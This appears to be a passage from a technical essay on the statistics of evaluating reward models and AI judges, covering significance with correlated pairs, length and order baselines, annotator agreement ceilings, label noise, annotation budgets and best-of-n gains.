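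Baig and colleagues describe Fable 5 as "narrowly above chance" and the other models as within two standard deviations of chance. For 92 independent pairs, an accuracy of 0.602 is 1.96 standard errors above chance. The accuracies they list for four parts of the benchmark imply that Fable 5 scored 55.5 out of 92, or 0.603, including half credit for a tie. This is just above that threshold but below 0.604, which is 2 standard errors above chance. The exact binomial p-value is just under 0.05 if the tie counts as a win and about 0.08 if it counts as a loss.

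Fable 5 also refused some questions. Baig and colleagues replaced each missing answer with the model's answer to the same question with the proposals in reverse order. If that was unavailable, they used its answer at a lower reasoning effort, and if that was unavailable too, they used the answer of another model, Claude Opus 4.8. This affected 9 of 184 combinations of pair and prompt version. A change in one verdict would be enough to move Fable 5 across the threshold.

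Each model judged every pair four times, seeing the proposals in both orders, with and without the research question that had motivated them. Baig and colleagues averaged the four probabilities and took one verdict per pair, so $n$ is 92. Wrongly treating the 368 answers as independent would give a threshold of 0.551 and place Fable 5 almost four standard errors above chance. Averaging makes a model's verdict less random, but it doesn't narrow the range of accuracies expected by chance, because under the null hypothesis each averaged verdict still has a 0.5 probability of matching the label.

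The shared proposals are a bigger problem. Four proposals appear in ten pairs each, and together they account for 40 of the 92 pairs. Before Baig and colleagues capped appearances, one proposal was in 40 of 166 pairs. Because the ratings in a pair must differ by at least two points, a proposal rated 4 or 5 is always preferred, and one rated 1 or 2 is always rejected. A judge that overrates one weak proposal can therefore get up to ten pairs wrong.

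Suppose a judge ranks the proposals by a consistent taste that has nothing to do with the researchers' taste. If two pairs have the same preferred proposal, the judge gets both right only when it ranks that proposal first of the three. The probability of this is 1/3, whereas it would be 1/4 for unrelated pairs. The difference of 1/12 adds to the variance for every ordered combination of two such pairs. If each of the four repeated proposals is always preferred or always rejected, there are $4 \times 10 \times 9 = 360$ such combinations, and the variance of the number right is

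$$92 \times \tfrac{1}{4} + 360 \times \tfrac{1}{12} = 23 + 30 = 53.$$

Under this assumption, the standard error of the accuracy rises from 0.052 to 0.079, the threshold rises from 0.602 to 0.655, and Fable 5 is only 1.3 standard errors above chance. The other 46 proposals appear about three times each on average, which would probably raise the standard error further.

Baig and colleagues also report results for the 52 pairs that don't include any of the four repeated proposals. Fable 5 scored 62%, below the 63.6% threshold for 52 pairs. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 27%, much further from 50%. Gemini's preferences may consistently run opposite to the researchers', or the remaining shared proposals may have produced an extreme score.

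Fable 5 is also the best of 19 models, and selecting the best of many inflates its score. If all 19 were guessing independently, the top score would average 59.6%, and at least one model would clear the upper threshold 38% of the time. A Bonferroni correction for 19 models would raise that threshold to 65.7%. The models probably make similar errors, so these figures somewhat overstate the effect of selection. But the 19 scores look much like guessing, with a mean of 52% and a standard deviation of 5.1 points, close to the 5.2 points expected from independent guesses on 92 pairs.

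Two findings favor Fable 5. Its accuracy rose from 48% at low reasoning effort to 60% at the highest. On the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different research questions, it scored 69% when it could see the questions, well above the 61.4% threshold for independent pairs. However, the 69% was the highest of 76 accuracies in a breakdown by model, type of pair and prompt version.

Fable 5 may well be better than chance, but 92 linked pairs can't establish that, or that the other models are performing at chance. A judge with a true accuracy of 0.60 would clear the significance threshold on only about half of all test sets with 92 independent pairs. A test with 80% power would need about 194 independent pairs.

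### Small samples within domains

Larger projects have the same difficulty when they report accuracy by domain. *DualEval* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used two reward models to score answers from 18 language models. One was the public Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, and the other was Arena's own reward model, trained on more than five million human preferences. The study checked both against human votes from Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena).

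| Domain | Comparisons | Chance threshold | Arena's model | Skywork model | 95% interval for Skywork |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 195 | 0.570 | 0.739 | 0.573 | 0.504 to 0.642 |
| Math | 120 | 0.589 | 0.875 | 0.708 | 0.627 to 0.789 |
| Other expert questions | 200 | 0.569 | 0.715 | 0.655 | 0.589 to 0.721 |
| Everyday questions | 376 | 0.551 | 0.742 | 0.596 | 0.546 to 0.646 |

All eight accuracies beat chance if the comparisons are independent. Skywork's 0.573 on coding exceeds the threshold for beating chance by only 0.003, less than the 0.005 that a single comparison contributes. Passing these thresholds does not show that both reward models are adequate for coding. Arena's model scored 17 percentage points higher on the same comparisons, and Skywork's interval includes accuracies barely above 0.5.

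### Rules that need no understanding

In ordinary classification, people often compare a model with the rule "always predict the most common class." Preference data has no most common class, because the order of the responses is arbitrary. The nearest equivalent is a rule based on a visible property of the responses, most obviously length.

*A Long Way to Go* (2023) measured the accuracy of always choosing the longer response and found it slightly above 0.5 on every preference dataset it examined. It also tried several ways of making reward models depend less on length, but few reduced the correlation between score and length without lowering accuracy. In a more recent dataset used by *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025), the preferred response was the longer one in 58% of comparisons, so always choosing the longer response would have an accuracy of about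 0.58.

Frick and colleagues included a baseline, NaiveVerbosityModel, that favors longer responses. Its accuracy on the human votes was 0.598, higher than 5 of the 13 trained reward models in their 2024 list. Even the least accurate reward model, at 0.566, was well above the 0.5 expected by chance. The most accurate, Athene-RM-70B, reached 0.666, so the length baseline's gain over chance was about 60% of the best reward model's.

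The length baseline did much worse in the part of the benchmark where one response is correct and the other isn't.

| Test | Accuracy of the length baseline |
|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (general knowledge) | 0.48 |
| MATH | 0.50 |
| GPQA (science) | 0.48 |
| MBPP-Plus (code) | 0.31 |
| IFEval (exact instructions) | 0.52 |
| Average | 0.46 |

The 0.31 on code means the longer answers were usually wrong. Ignoring ties, picking the shorter answer would have scored about 0.69, and only one of the 15 reward models and judges in the table beat that, with 0.74. Developers should therefore consider both a rule and its opposite as baselines, and choose between them on separate data, because choosing on the test labels would give the baseline an unfair advantage.

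Another rule is to always choose the response from the stronger language model. This works if the test set pairs strong models with weak ones. When Frick and colleagues collected new votes on Chatbot Arena, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct had a rating of 1228 and Llama-3-8B-Instruct had 1152. On the usual Elo scale, a model with a 76-point lead wins about 61% of votes that aren't ties, so the rule would have an accuracy of about 0.61 on comparisons between these two. A reward model could do equally well by recognizing the stronger model's style, without judging the particular answer.

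To compute this baseline, the developers need a ranking of the language models from other data. If both responses always come from the same language model, as in the invented test set, the rule cannot favor either one and its accuracy is 0.5.

The developers can also score each response without its prompt. The reward model then can't detect that a response answers the wrong question. If its accuracy is 0.70 with prompts and 0.68 without them, most of that accuracy comes from properties of the responses alone, such as tone, formatting or obvious errors. The reward model may be making little use of the prompts, or the test set may contain few comparisons where the prompt matters.

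A large drop is harder to interpret. Reward models are trained on prompts and responses together, so some of the drop may occur just because the input is unfamiliar. Training a separate model on responses alone avoids this but takes more compute.

The closest published example in these benchmarks is TASTE, which tested judges with the research question hidden. On the 18 pairs whose two proposals answered the same question, five leading models averaged 29% accuracy with the question and 47% without it. Their average accuracy on the other pairs didn't change. Baig and colleagues attribute the difference to the judges giving too much weight to how well a proposal answers the question, which their instructions told them not to do. The sample is tiny, and even without the question the models did no better than chance. The instructions also stayed in place, so this is a milder change than removing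 everything except the response.

Judges that see both responses at once should also be checked for order bias. If the preferred response comes first in 55% of a test set, always choosing the first gives an accuracy of 0.55. In TASTE, reversing the order changed some models' stated probabilities by an average of up to 25 percentage points. A reward model that scores each response separately can't have this bias.

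*Preference learning in shades of gray* gave reward models four simple features in addition to the text: length, signs of a refusal, toxicity, and similarity between prompt and response. It found that each feature had a weak effect alone, but that together they influenced preferences. A logistic regression on the differences in such features between the two responses may therefore be a stronger baseline than a rule that uses only one of them. It would be fitted to the training comparisons and tested on the held-out set.

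### How an accuracy of 0.70 can hide a shortcut

Suppose the longer response won 600 of the 1,000 invented comparisons and the shorter one won 400. Reward model A gets 492 of the 600 right and 208 of the 400.

| | Longer response won | Shorter response won | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A right | 492 | 208 | 700 |
| A wrong | 108 | 192 | 300 |
| A's accuracy | 0.82 | 0.52 | 0.70 |
| Accuracy of "pick the longer" | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.60 |

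When people preferred the shorter response, A's accuracy was 0.52, which is close to chance. If the comparisons are independent, the interval runs from 0.47 to 0.57. The overall accuracy doesn't show this weakness because A scored higher on the larger group, where people preferred the longer response.

A seems to combine real information about quality with a strong preference for length. It picked the longer response in 492 + 192 = 684 comparisons. A weighted coin that picked the longer response equally often would be right in 68% of the first group and 32% of the second, and A does much better in both. Judging A by the 0.52 alone would therefore underrate it.

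The plain average of the two accuracies is $(0.82 + 0.52)/2 = 0.67$. On a test set where longer and shorter responses were preferred equally often, A would have this accuracy if its accuracy within each group stayed the same, and the length rule would have an accuracy of 0.50.

Now suppose B is right on 456 of the 600 pairs where the longer response won (0.76) and 264 of the 400 where the shorter one won (0.66). Its overall lead is still 0.020, but it leads by 0.14 when the shorter response won and trails by 0.06 when the longer one won. Developers who worry that their policy will become long-winded have a much better reason to choose B than its overall lead.

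Differences like this occur in real reward models. Frick and colleagues list separate results for votes where the shorter response won.

| Reward model | All votes | Shorter response won |
|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | 0.666 | 0.558 |
| Starling-RM-34B | 0.629 | 0.392 |
| Eurus-RM-7B | 0.620 | 0.398 |
| NaiveVerbosityModel | 0.598 | 0.061 |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 0.593 | 0.627 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 0.566 | 0.545 |

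Starling-RM-34B is more accurate than Nemotron overall but far less accurate on votes where the shorter response won. Nemotron has the highest accuracy of all the reward models and judges on those votes, although its overall accuracy is slightly below the length baseline's.

A reward model can be less accurate than the length baseline and still measure quality better. Frick and colleagues also used each reward model to rank the 20 language models that had written the responses, and compared that ranking with the one from human votes. The rank correlation was 0.95 for Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B and only 0.34 for the length baseline, although the baseline was more accurate on single comparisons.

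A small difference in accuracy between the two groups doesn't prove a length bias. Suppose the longer response is truly better in 62.5% of comparisons and annotators mislabel 10% of comparisons at random. The longer response then wins 60% of the time, as in the invented test set. A reward model that picks the truly better response 80% of the time, regardless of length, would have an accuracy of 0.76 when the longer response won and 0.71 when the shorter one won, because a larger share of the "shorter won" labels are wrong. Such noise could explain a gap of five points, but not A's gap of 30.

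### Testing the gap to a rule

A simple rule can be treated as a second reward model and tested against A on the same comparisons. The rule is right whenever the longer response won, so the discordant comparisons are already in the table above. Only A is right on 208 and only the rule is right on 108. A's lead is 0.100, and the standard error formula for paired comparisons gives

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.316 - 0.100^2}{1000}} = 0.0175.$$

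The interval, which is not adjusted for shared prompts, runs from 0.066 to 0.134. A is therefore clearly more accurate than the length rule, even though it depends heavily on length. Developers should report both the test against the rule and the breakdown by length, because they measure different things.

Each group in a breakdown needs its own count and interval, and developers should choose the groups before looking at the results. One useful group contains only pairs of nearly equal length, where preferring longer responses can't raise accuracy much.

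Showing that a reward model beats a good baseline takes many more comparisons than showing that it beats chance. If the model's true accuracy is 0.65, about 85 independent comparisons are enough to detect its advantage over chance with 80% power. Detecting its advantage over a length rule with an accuracy of 0.60 takes about 930 if the model and the rule disagree on 30% of comparisons.

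## How human disagreement limits the accuracy

Reward model A matched 700 of the 1,000 invented labels, but even a perfect reward model couldn't have matched all of them. Each label records one person's choice, and someone else might have chosen the other response. To judge how good 0.700 is, the developers need an estimate of the accuracy ceiling, the highest accuracy any predictor could reach on labels like these.

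### From agreement to a ceiling

For one comparison, let $p$ be the share of people who prefer the first response, and suppose a randomly chosen person supplies the label. A predictor that sees only the prompt and the responses can do no better than pick the response most people prefer. It then matches the label with probability $\max(p,1-p)$. If 80% of people prefer the first response, even the best predictor has a 20% chance of missing the label. The ceiling for a test set is the average over its comparisons:

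$$\text{ceiling} = \text{average of } \max(p,\,1-p).$$

The developers don't know $p$, so they can't compute this directly. But they can ask a second person to label the same comparisons. Two randomly chosen people pick the same response with probability $p^2+(1-p)^2$, so their agreement rate is

$$a = \text{average of } \big[p^2+(1-p)^2\big].$$

To connect the two, write $\max(p,1-p)$ as $0.5+t$, where $t$ is 0 for an even split and 0.5 if everyone agrees. Then $p^2+(1-p)^2 = (0.5+t)^2+(0.5-t)^2 = 0.5+2t^2$, which gives

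$$\text{ceiling} = 0.5+\text{average of } t, \qquad a = 0.5+2\times\text{average of } t^2.$$

Since $t$ is at most 0.5, $2t^2$ is never larger than $t$, and the ceiling is therefore at least $a$. The average of $t$ also can't exceed the square root of the average of $t^2$, because the difference between the average square and the squared average is a variance, which is never negative. Together these give

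$$a \;\le\; \text{ceiling} \;\le\; 0.5+0.5\sqrt{2a-1}.$$

| Agreement | Lowest possible ceiling | Highest possible ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.82 |
| 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.84 |
| 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.89 |

With an agreement rate of 0.73, the ceiling on accuracy is 0.84 if every comparison splits people 84 to 16, and 0.73 if everyone agrees on 46% of the comparisons and people split evenly on the rest. Real test sets presumably fall in between.

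Two or three votes per comparison can't distinguish between these two patterns, one in which every comparison splits people 84 to 16 and one in which people agree completely on some comparisons and split evenly on the rest. In both, three people would be unanimous on 59.5% of comparisons. Four votes can distinguish them, because 11% of comparisons would end in a two-against-two tie in the first pattern and 20% in the second.

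Suppose the developers have a second annotator label a random 300 of their comparisons, and this annotator agrees with the first on 219, a rate of 0.73 (95% interval 0.68 to 0.78). Given this sampling error and the unknown pattern of disagreement, the ceiling on accuracy could be anywhere from 0.68 to 0.87. Reward model A may therefore be close to the ceiling or well below it.

### Why a model can match more labels than a person does

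Suppose every comparison splits people 84 to 16. A second person matches the first person's label only 73% of the time, because either of them may be in the minority. A reward model that always picks the majority's choice matches the first person's label 84% of the time. The model scores higher because it predicts what most people prefer, while each annotator reports a personal preference, not because it judges the responses better. A person who tried to guess the majority's choice might do just as well.

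In Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), the reward model scored 86% on a test of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness that Anthropic had built earlier, while people averaged 75%. The model matched the test's labels more often than the average person did, which doesn't require better judgment than the group as a whole.

A reward model given the judge's identity can exceed the ceiling, because it can predict that person's preferences instead of the majority's. But people don't always repeat their own choices. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants judged 75 comparisons again after three days and preferred the same response in 68.0% of them. Applying the formula to this self-agreement rate gives a ceiling between 0.68 and 0.80, even for a model tailored to each participant. This estimate is rough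 because it is based on only 75 comparisons.

### Agreement and accuracy in two projects from 2022

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained with RLHF. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors as labelers and measured how often they agreed with each other. It also hired a second group that produced no training data. To test whether reward models generalized to new people, OpenAI split the original labelers into five groups, trained a reward model on the labels from four groups and tested it on the fifth, then repeated this with each group held out in turn.

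| Whose choices | Agreement | Implied ceiling | Reward-model accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT, labelers who supplied training data | 72.6 ± 1.5% | 0.73 to 0.84 | 72.4 ± 0.4% |
| InstructGPT, original labelers left out of training in turn | – | – | 69.6 ± 0.9% |
| InstructGPT, separately hired labelers | 77.3 ± 1.3% | 0.77 to 0.87 | – |
| Anthropic, researchers compared with crowdworkers | about 63% | at least 0.63 | plotted as a curve |

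InstructGPT's reward models matched labelers' preferences almost exactly as often as the labelers agreed with each other. The models may not have reached the limit, because the highest possible accuracy could have been up to 11 points higher. Accuracy fell by about 3 points on labelers left out of training, so a small part of what the models had learned was specific to the labelers who supplied the training data. The left-out labelers, who were hired separately, agreed with each other more often than the original ones did, although only the original ones had passed a screening test.

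Anthropic's 63% is how often researchers agreed with crowdworkers, not how often crowdworkers agreed with each other. The ceiling on accuracy at predicting crowdworker labels is at least 63%, because the researchers' choices matched that share of them. It could be much higher, since the crowdworkers could have agreed with each other almost perfectly while disagreeing with the researchers. Anthropic had also removed comparisons with the weakest preferences from its data, which probably raised the ceiling.

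In the first RewardBench paper, Lambert and colleagues wrote that older test sets, such as Anthropic's data and OpenAI's comparisons of summaries, have accuracy ceilings between 60 and 70% because annotators disagree. If 60 to 70% is how often annotators agree, the paper treats the agreement rate as the ceiling, but the ceiling can be higher. An agreement rate of 60% allows a ceiling of up to 72%, and one of 70% allows up to 82%. For the summaries, OpenAI reported that researchers agreed with each other 73 ± 4% of the time. If the annotators agreed as often, the ceiling is about 73% or higher.

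The RewardBench results also cast doubt on the statement, though they don't disprove it. Nine of the top 20 open models averaged more than 70% on four older test sets, and the best averaged 75.3%. The helpfulness comparisons and the summaries are only two of those sets. If the best model had scored 70% on both, it would have needed an average of about 81% on the other two, which is high but possible.

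### Correcting for label errors

So far, we have treated labels as preferences, so annotators could disagree without anyone being wrong. When a question has a right answer, we can treat a disagreement as a labeling error and estimate how accurate the reward model would be on error-free labels. The simplest correction assumes that each label has the same probability $e$ of being wrong, and that errors are independent of each other and of whether the reward model is right.

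Two labels agree if both are right or both are wrong, so $a = (1-e)^2+e^2$, and therefore $1-2e = \sqrt{2a-1}$. If $q$ is the accuracy on error-free labels, the reward model matches an actual label when both are right or both are wrong:

$$\text{observed accuracy} = q(1-e)+(1-q)e.$$

Solving for $q$ gives

$$q = 0.5+\frac{\text{observed accuracy}-0.5}{\sqrt{2a-1}}.$$

With an agreement rate of 0.73, the error rate is 0.16 and the square root is 0.68. Reward model A's accuracy of 0.700 then corresponds to about 0.80 on error-free labels, and its confidence interval of 0.666 to 0.734 becomes 0.745 to 0.845. The correction increases B's lead from 0.020 to 0.029, but it widens the interval on the lead by the same factor, so the evidence that B is better is no stronger.

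The corrected figure can be badly wrong if errors are concentrated on close comparisons. In the earlier test set, people all agree on 46% of comparisons and split evenly on 54%. A reward model will match about half the labels on the evenly split comparisons, whichever responses it prefers. To reach 0.70 overall, it must match 93% of the labels on the rest. The labels on the evenly split comparisons carry no information about which response is better. If one response in each of these pairs really is better, perhaps because the other contains a subtle mistake, the reward model might prefer the better one every time or never. Its accuracy on error-free labels could therefore be anywhere from 0.43 to 0.97.

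Annotators appear to be less reliable on close comparisons. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) examined HelpSteer3, where several people judged each pair of responses and rated the strength of their preference. The paper set aside one person's judgment and kept only cases where all the others, at least two people, preferred the same response. The remaining person agreed more often when the others' preferences were stronger. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, participants repeated 73.9% of their "much better" choices but only 58.6% of their "slightly better" ones. These percentages imply 34 of 46 and 17 of 29, so the gap is only about 1.4 standard errors.

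Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* that complex or ambiguous prompts draw more disagreement and that methods assuming a uniform error rate don't fit preference data. They used software to flag labels that might be wrong. It flagged 3.6% of the labels in HelpSteer, 39% in a dataset from Anthropic and 48% in SHP, a collection of human preferences from Stanford. A flag may also mean that the software's own prediction was wrong, so these percentages shouldn't be read as human error rates. If 48% of SHP's labels really were wrong at random, no reward model could score above 0.52 on it.

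The correction also fails if annotators make the same mistakes. Suppose a reward model has a corrected accuracy of 0.80, but most people prefer the wrong response in 10% of comparisons. The model's true accuracy is 0.70 if it makes all of those mistakes too, and 0.90 if it avoids them all. Agreement between annotators can't reveal such errors. Anthropic's crowdworkers, for example, often preferred responses with web links that didn't work. In three cases on Anthropic's test of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, its reward model confidently preferred a sophisticated-sounding but misleading answer to one that admitted ignorance.

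### The choice of annotators

All these formulas treat annotators as random members of one group. In *Whose Gold?*, Jha (2026) tested how much the choice of group matters, using MultiPref, a dataset of 10,461 comparisons of responses from six language models. Two crowdworkers and two screened experts labeled each comparison on a five-point scale that includes ties.

The two experts gave different labels in 50.1% of comparisons. This figure can't go into the ceiling formula because it may include comparisons where only one expert chose a tie, as well as those where the two preferred opposite responses. Jha then looked at the 2,885 comparisons where the two experts agreed with each other and the two crowdworkers agreed with each other. The two groups still gave different labels in 23.6% of these and preferred opposite responses in 9.2%. A reward model that always picked the experts' choice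 would be marked wrong in that 9.2% if tested on crowd labels.

The 9.2% probably understates the difference because these comparisons are easier than the rest. Across all 10,461 comparisons, the share with opposite majorities ranges from 2.5% to 29.8%, depending on the rule for split votes. The groups disagreed about as often when the language models that wrote the two responses were far apart in quality as when they were close. This is consistent with the findings on close comparisons, because a strong model and a weak one can write equally good answers to a particular prompt.

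Jha also tested three language models as judges, and all three agreed more often with the crowd than with the experts, by 3.7 to 6.9 percentage points. Changing the annotators can therefore shift a judge's accuracy by more than the two-point difference between reward models A and B. Jha didn't test trained reward models, but a similar effect seems likely.

These differences can disappear in averages. Jha's ranking of the six language models was the same with the experts' labels as with the crowd's. This was partly luck, because two of the models were only 0.8 percentage points apart and had a 38% chance of swapping places. With ten models spread evenly over the same range, Jha estimates an 86% chance that at least one would change position.

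### Majority votes

A common way to reduce noise is to collect several votes per comparison and use the majority as the label. This raises the highest possible accuracy only if most people share a preference. The table shows the highest possible accuracy on majority labels for the two patterns that give an agreement rate of 0.73.

| Votes per comparison | Every comparison splits 84 to 16 | 46% unanimous, 54% evenly split |
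|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.84 | 0.73 |
| 3 | 0.93 | 0.73 |
| 5 | 0.97 | 0.73 |

When people are evenly split, the majority of five votes is as random as a single vote. So you can't compare accuracy on majority labels with accuracy on single votes unless you know how people's preferences are distributed.

Comparing an annotator with a majority that includes their own vote also overstates their reliability. If two annotators agree 73% of the time, each matches the majority of three votes 86.5% of the time when one of those votes is theirs. If every comparison splits 84 to 16, they match the majority of three other people only 79% of the time. In an extreme case, *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* found 100% agreement when it checked HelpSteer3's combined labels against the annotations that had produced them, so it disregarded the check.

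Majority labels also hide the difference between a vote of 5 to 0 and one of 3 to 2, while vote shares let developers see which comparisons divided people. In *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) compared reward models trained on the share of votes for each response with models trained on majority labels. They tested both on the human votes from Frick and colleagues. Using vote shares raised accuracy from 57.1% to 59.3% with training data from MultiPref, and from 60.3% to 60.9% with HelpSteer3. Vote shares did not always improve accuracy, however. On RewardBench, the model trained on MultiPref's vote shares scored 71.7%, compared with 75.9% for the model trained on its majority labels.

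### Filtering out disagreement

Instead of combining votes, one can drop the comparisons on which annotators disagree. This raises a reward model's accuracy without any change to the model. Suppose two people label every comparison and agree on 73%. Where they disagree, the reward model always matches exactly one of them, so its accuracy there is 0.50. If its overall accuracy is 0.70, its accuracy on the remaining comparisons must be

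$$\frac{0.70-0.27\times 0.50}{0.73} = 0.77.$$

This holds however the disagreement is distributed, as long as the overall accuracy counts both annotators' labels. Keeping only the comparisons on which two annotators agree still leaves some unclear ones. If people split evenly on 54% of comparisons and all agree on the rest, two annotators will agree by chance on half of the evenly split comparisons, and these will make up 37% of the filtered test set.

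Baig and colleagues measured the effect of filtering when they built TASTE, their benchmark of AI safety research proposals. Four researchers rated each group of proposals, then split into two pairs to discuss their disagreements. Baig and colleagues measured agreement by comparing each researcher's preferences with those of the other pair, so two people who had persuaded each other didn't count as agreeing.

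| Preferences included | Before discussion | After discussion |
|---|---|---|
| All | 53% | 49% |
| Only those with strong confidence | 59% | 68% |

Agreement rose from 53% to 68% only among the 65 of 353 comparisons where researchers were strongly confident in their preferences after discussion. Discussion alone didn't raise it. The margin of error for the 68% is about 11 points, so it's hard to tell how much discussion added to the effect of filtering by confidence.

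Agreement rose further, to 83%, when the ratings had to differ by at least two points, but this left fewer than 20 comparisons. For the final benchmark, Baig and colleagues therefore added pairs of proposals that answered different research questions. They estimated 77% agreement from 85 of the 92 pairs. For pairs rated by different people, they had to compare one researcher's score for the first proposal with another's score for the second, which probably makes the estimate slightly too low.

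Baig and colleagues call this 77% "expert human performance", but a model could score higher. The labels come from researchers who were strongly confident, while the researchers who checked them could have any level of confidence. As with Anthropic's data, agreement between two different groups gives only a lower bound on the highest accuracy a model could reach.

The recorded discussions also show why researchers disagreed. In 17% of cases one of them had misread the proposal, in 6% both found the text confusing, and in 9% one didn't know about earlier work. Discussion can correct at least some of these problems. But 23% of disagreements came from different expectations about, for example, how well a technique would generalize, and another 21% from how researchers weighed importance, novelty and feasibility. Treating these as label errors would be misleading, because more careful reading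 wouldn't remove them.

Filtering is reasonable for testing whether a reward model can recognize clear differences in quality. But accuracy on the filtered pairs is a poor guide to how well the model will choose between similar responses, which is often what developers need it for. When a policy improves, more of its responses are good, and choosing between them gets harder. Anthropic found that its reward model was less accurate on pairs where both responses had high scores. It gave several possible reasons, including that the responses in such pairs are more similar and that the training data contained few very good responses.

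Developers can keep close comparisons and record how strong each preference is. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* tested models only on the "much better" choices because people were less consistent on the "slightly better" ones. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) instead trained reward models to predict the strength of each preference, learning from the data how large a score difference each level requires. On held-out data, the models' predictions were within one level of the human rating about 85% of the time. Reporting accuracy separately for each level would show how well a reward model handles close comparisons without obscuring its results on clear ones.

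### More comparisons or more votes

Anyone with a fixed annotation budget must choose between labeling more comparisons and collecting more votes on each. *Forest vs Tree* (Pandita, Korn and colleagues, 2025) simulated this choice by varying the total number of ratings from 100 to 50,000 and the number per item from 1 to 500. The simulations used patterns of disagreement from data on toxic comments, chatbot safety, offensive content and tweets about jobs. In each simulation, one model's answers followed the same distribution as people's and the other's contained added noise. The study measured how reliably a statistical test could tell the two models apart.

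*Building better AI benchmarks* (Korn and Welty, 2026) reports that the best balance between more items and more raters per item depended on what was measured. For accuracy against the majority vote, adding items generally helps more than adding raters. Measuring the full range of opinion requires more raters, often more than ten per item, because a few votes can't reliably distinguish a 60 to 40 split from a 90 to 10 split with the same majority. With the right measure and balance, about 1,000 ratings in total were enough for each dataset.

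None of these datasets contains comparisons between two responses, but a calculation for reward models gives the same answer for accuracy. Suppose the developers can pay for 1,000 votes and count how many match the reward model's choice. At an accuracy of 0.70 and an agreement rate of 0.73, the variance of a single result is 0.21. Of this, $(1-0.73)/2 = 0.135$ comes from differences between people judging the same comparison, and the other 0.075 comes from differences between comparisons. With $N$ independent comparisons and $K$ votes on each,

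$$\text{standard error} = \sqrt{\frac{0.075+0.135/K}{N}}.$$

| Votes per comparison | Comparisons | Half-width of the 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 0.028 |
| 2 | 500 | 0.033 |
| 5 | 200 | 0.044 |
| 10 | 100 | 0.058 |

Collecting more votes per comparison reduces only the noise from people, while collecting more comparisons also reduces the noise from which comparisons were sampled. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) found the same pattern in real ratings, where studies with one rating per document ranked systems more consistently than studies with two ratings per document and half as many documents.

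This advice can reverse with other measures. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) found cases where as many as 100 ratings per item gave more reproducible results than fewer ratings on more items. The number of people matters too, because each rater has habits that affect everything they label. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) accounted for these habits and found that reliable tests needed larger budgets and more raters. For one measure on the chatbot safety data, the best number of raters per item rose from 40 to 100.

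For the invented test set, the developers should spend most of their budget on one label per comparison, spread over many annotators. They also need a second label on a random subset, such as the 300 comparisons above, to measure how often annotators agree. To learn whether people are mildly divided on most comparisons or evenly split on some of them, they need at least four labels on each comparison in a subset.

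## How much information an accuracy of 0.65 to 0.75 carries

Even when the developers know the highest accuracy anyone could reach, they don't know how closely reward model A's scores follow response quality. To estimate that, they need an assumption about how quality and scores vary together. The simplest assumption gives a formula for converting accuracy into a correlation, and the correlation shows how much they gain by letting the reward model choose responses.

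### From accuracy to correlation

Assume that every response has a true quality, and that among responses to the same prompt, quality and score have a joint normal distribution with correlation $\rho$. Each then follows a bell curve, and average quality rises linearly with the score. The scores carry no information about quality when $\rho$ is 0 and rank the responses exactly by quality when $\rho$ is 1.

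For two responses to a prompt, the difference in quality and the difference in score are also jointly normal, with the same correlation and an average of zero. The reward model is right if both differences have the same sign. *Comparison of Spearman's rho and Kendall's tau* (2010) gives the probability that both are positive as $\tfrac14\big(1+\tfrac{2}{\pi}\arcsin\rho\big)$, a result known as Sheppard's theorem. Both are negative equally often, so doubling gives

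$$\text{accuracy} = 0.5+\frac{\arcsin\rho}{\pi}, \qquad \rho = \sin\big(\pi\,(\text{accuracy}-0.5)\big).$$

| Accuracy | Correlation $\rho$ | $\rho^2$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.60 | 0.31 | 0.10 |
| 0.65 | 0.45 | 0.21 |
| 0.70 | 0.59 | 0.35 |
| 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.90 |

The last column is the share of the variation in quality that the scores account for, which is only about a third at an accuracy of 0.70.

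The same assumption can be written as score = quality + independent noise. At an accuracy of 0.70, the noise has a standard deviation 1.38 times that of quality. An extra point of score then comes with only $\rho^2 = 0.35$ extra points of quality on average, so responses selected for high scores tend to be worse than their scores suggest. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, used this version to predict how much of a gain in score is a gain in quality at each accuracy. They solved it numerically, but the arcsine formula gives the exact answer. Some best-of-n results for trained reward models were far from the predicted curve. They suspect that those reward models had errors other than independent noise.

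### The gain from best-of-n

Let $\sigma$ be the standard deviation of quality among responses to a prompt, and $E_n$ the expected highest value in $n$ draws from a standard normal distribution. The response with the highest score is on average $E_n$ standard deviations above the mean score. Its quality is above average by only $\rho$ times as many standard deviations, so

$$\text{expected gain in quality} = \rho\,\sigma\,E_n.$$

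Choosing by true quality would gain $\sigma E_n$, so the reward model captures the fraction $\rho$ of the possible gain.

With 16 responses, perfect selection gains an average of $E_n = 1.77$ standard deviations in quality. Selecting with a reward model whose accuracy is 0.65, 0.70 or 0.75 gains 0.80, 1.04 or 1.25 standard deviations, respectively. Perfect selection from four responses would gain 1.03, so a reward model with an accuracy of 0.70 needs about four times as many responses for the same gain. The response it chooses from 16 would still have higher quality than a new random response in about 78% of comparisons, against 94% for perfect selection.

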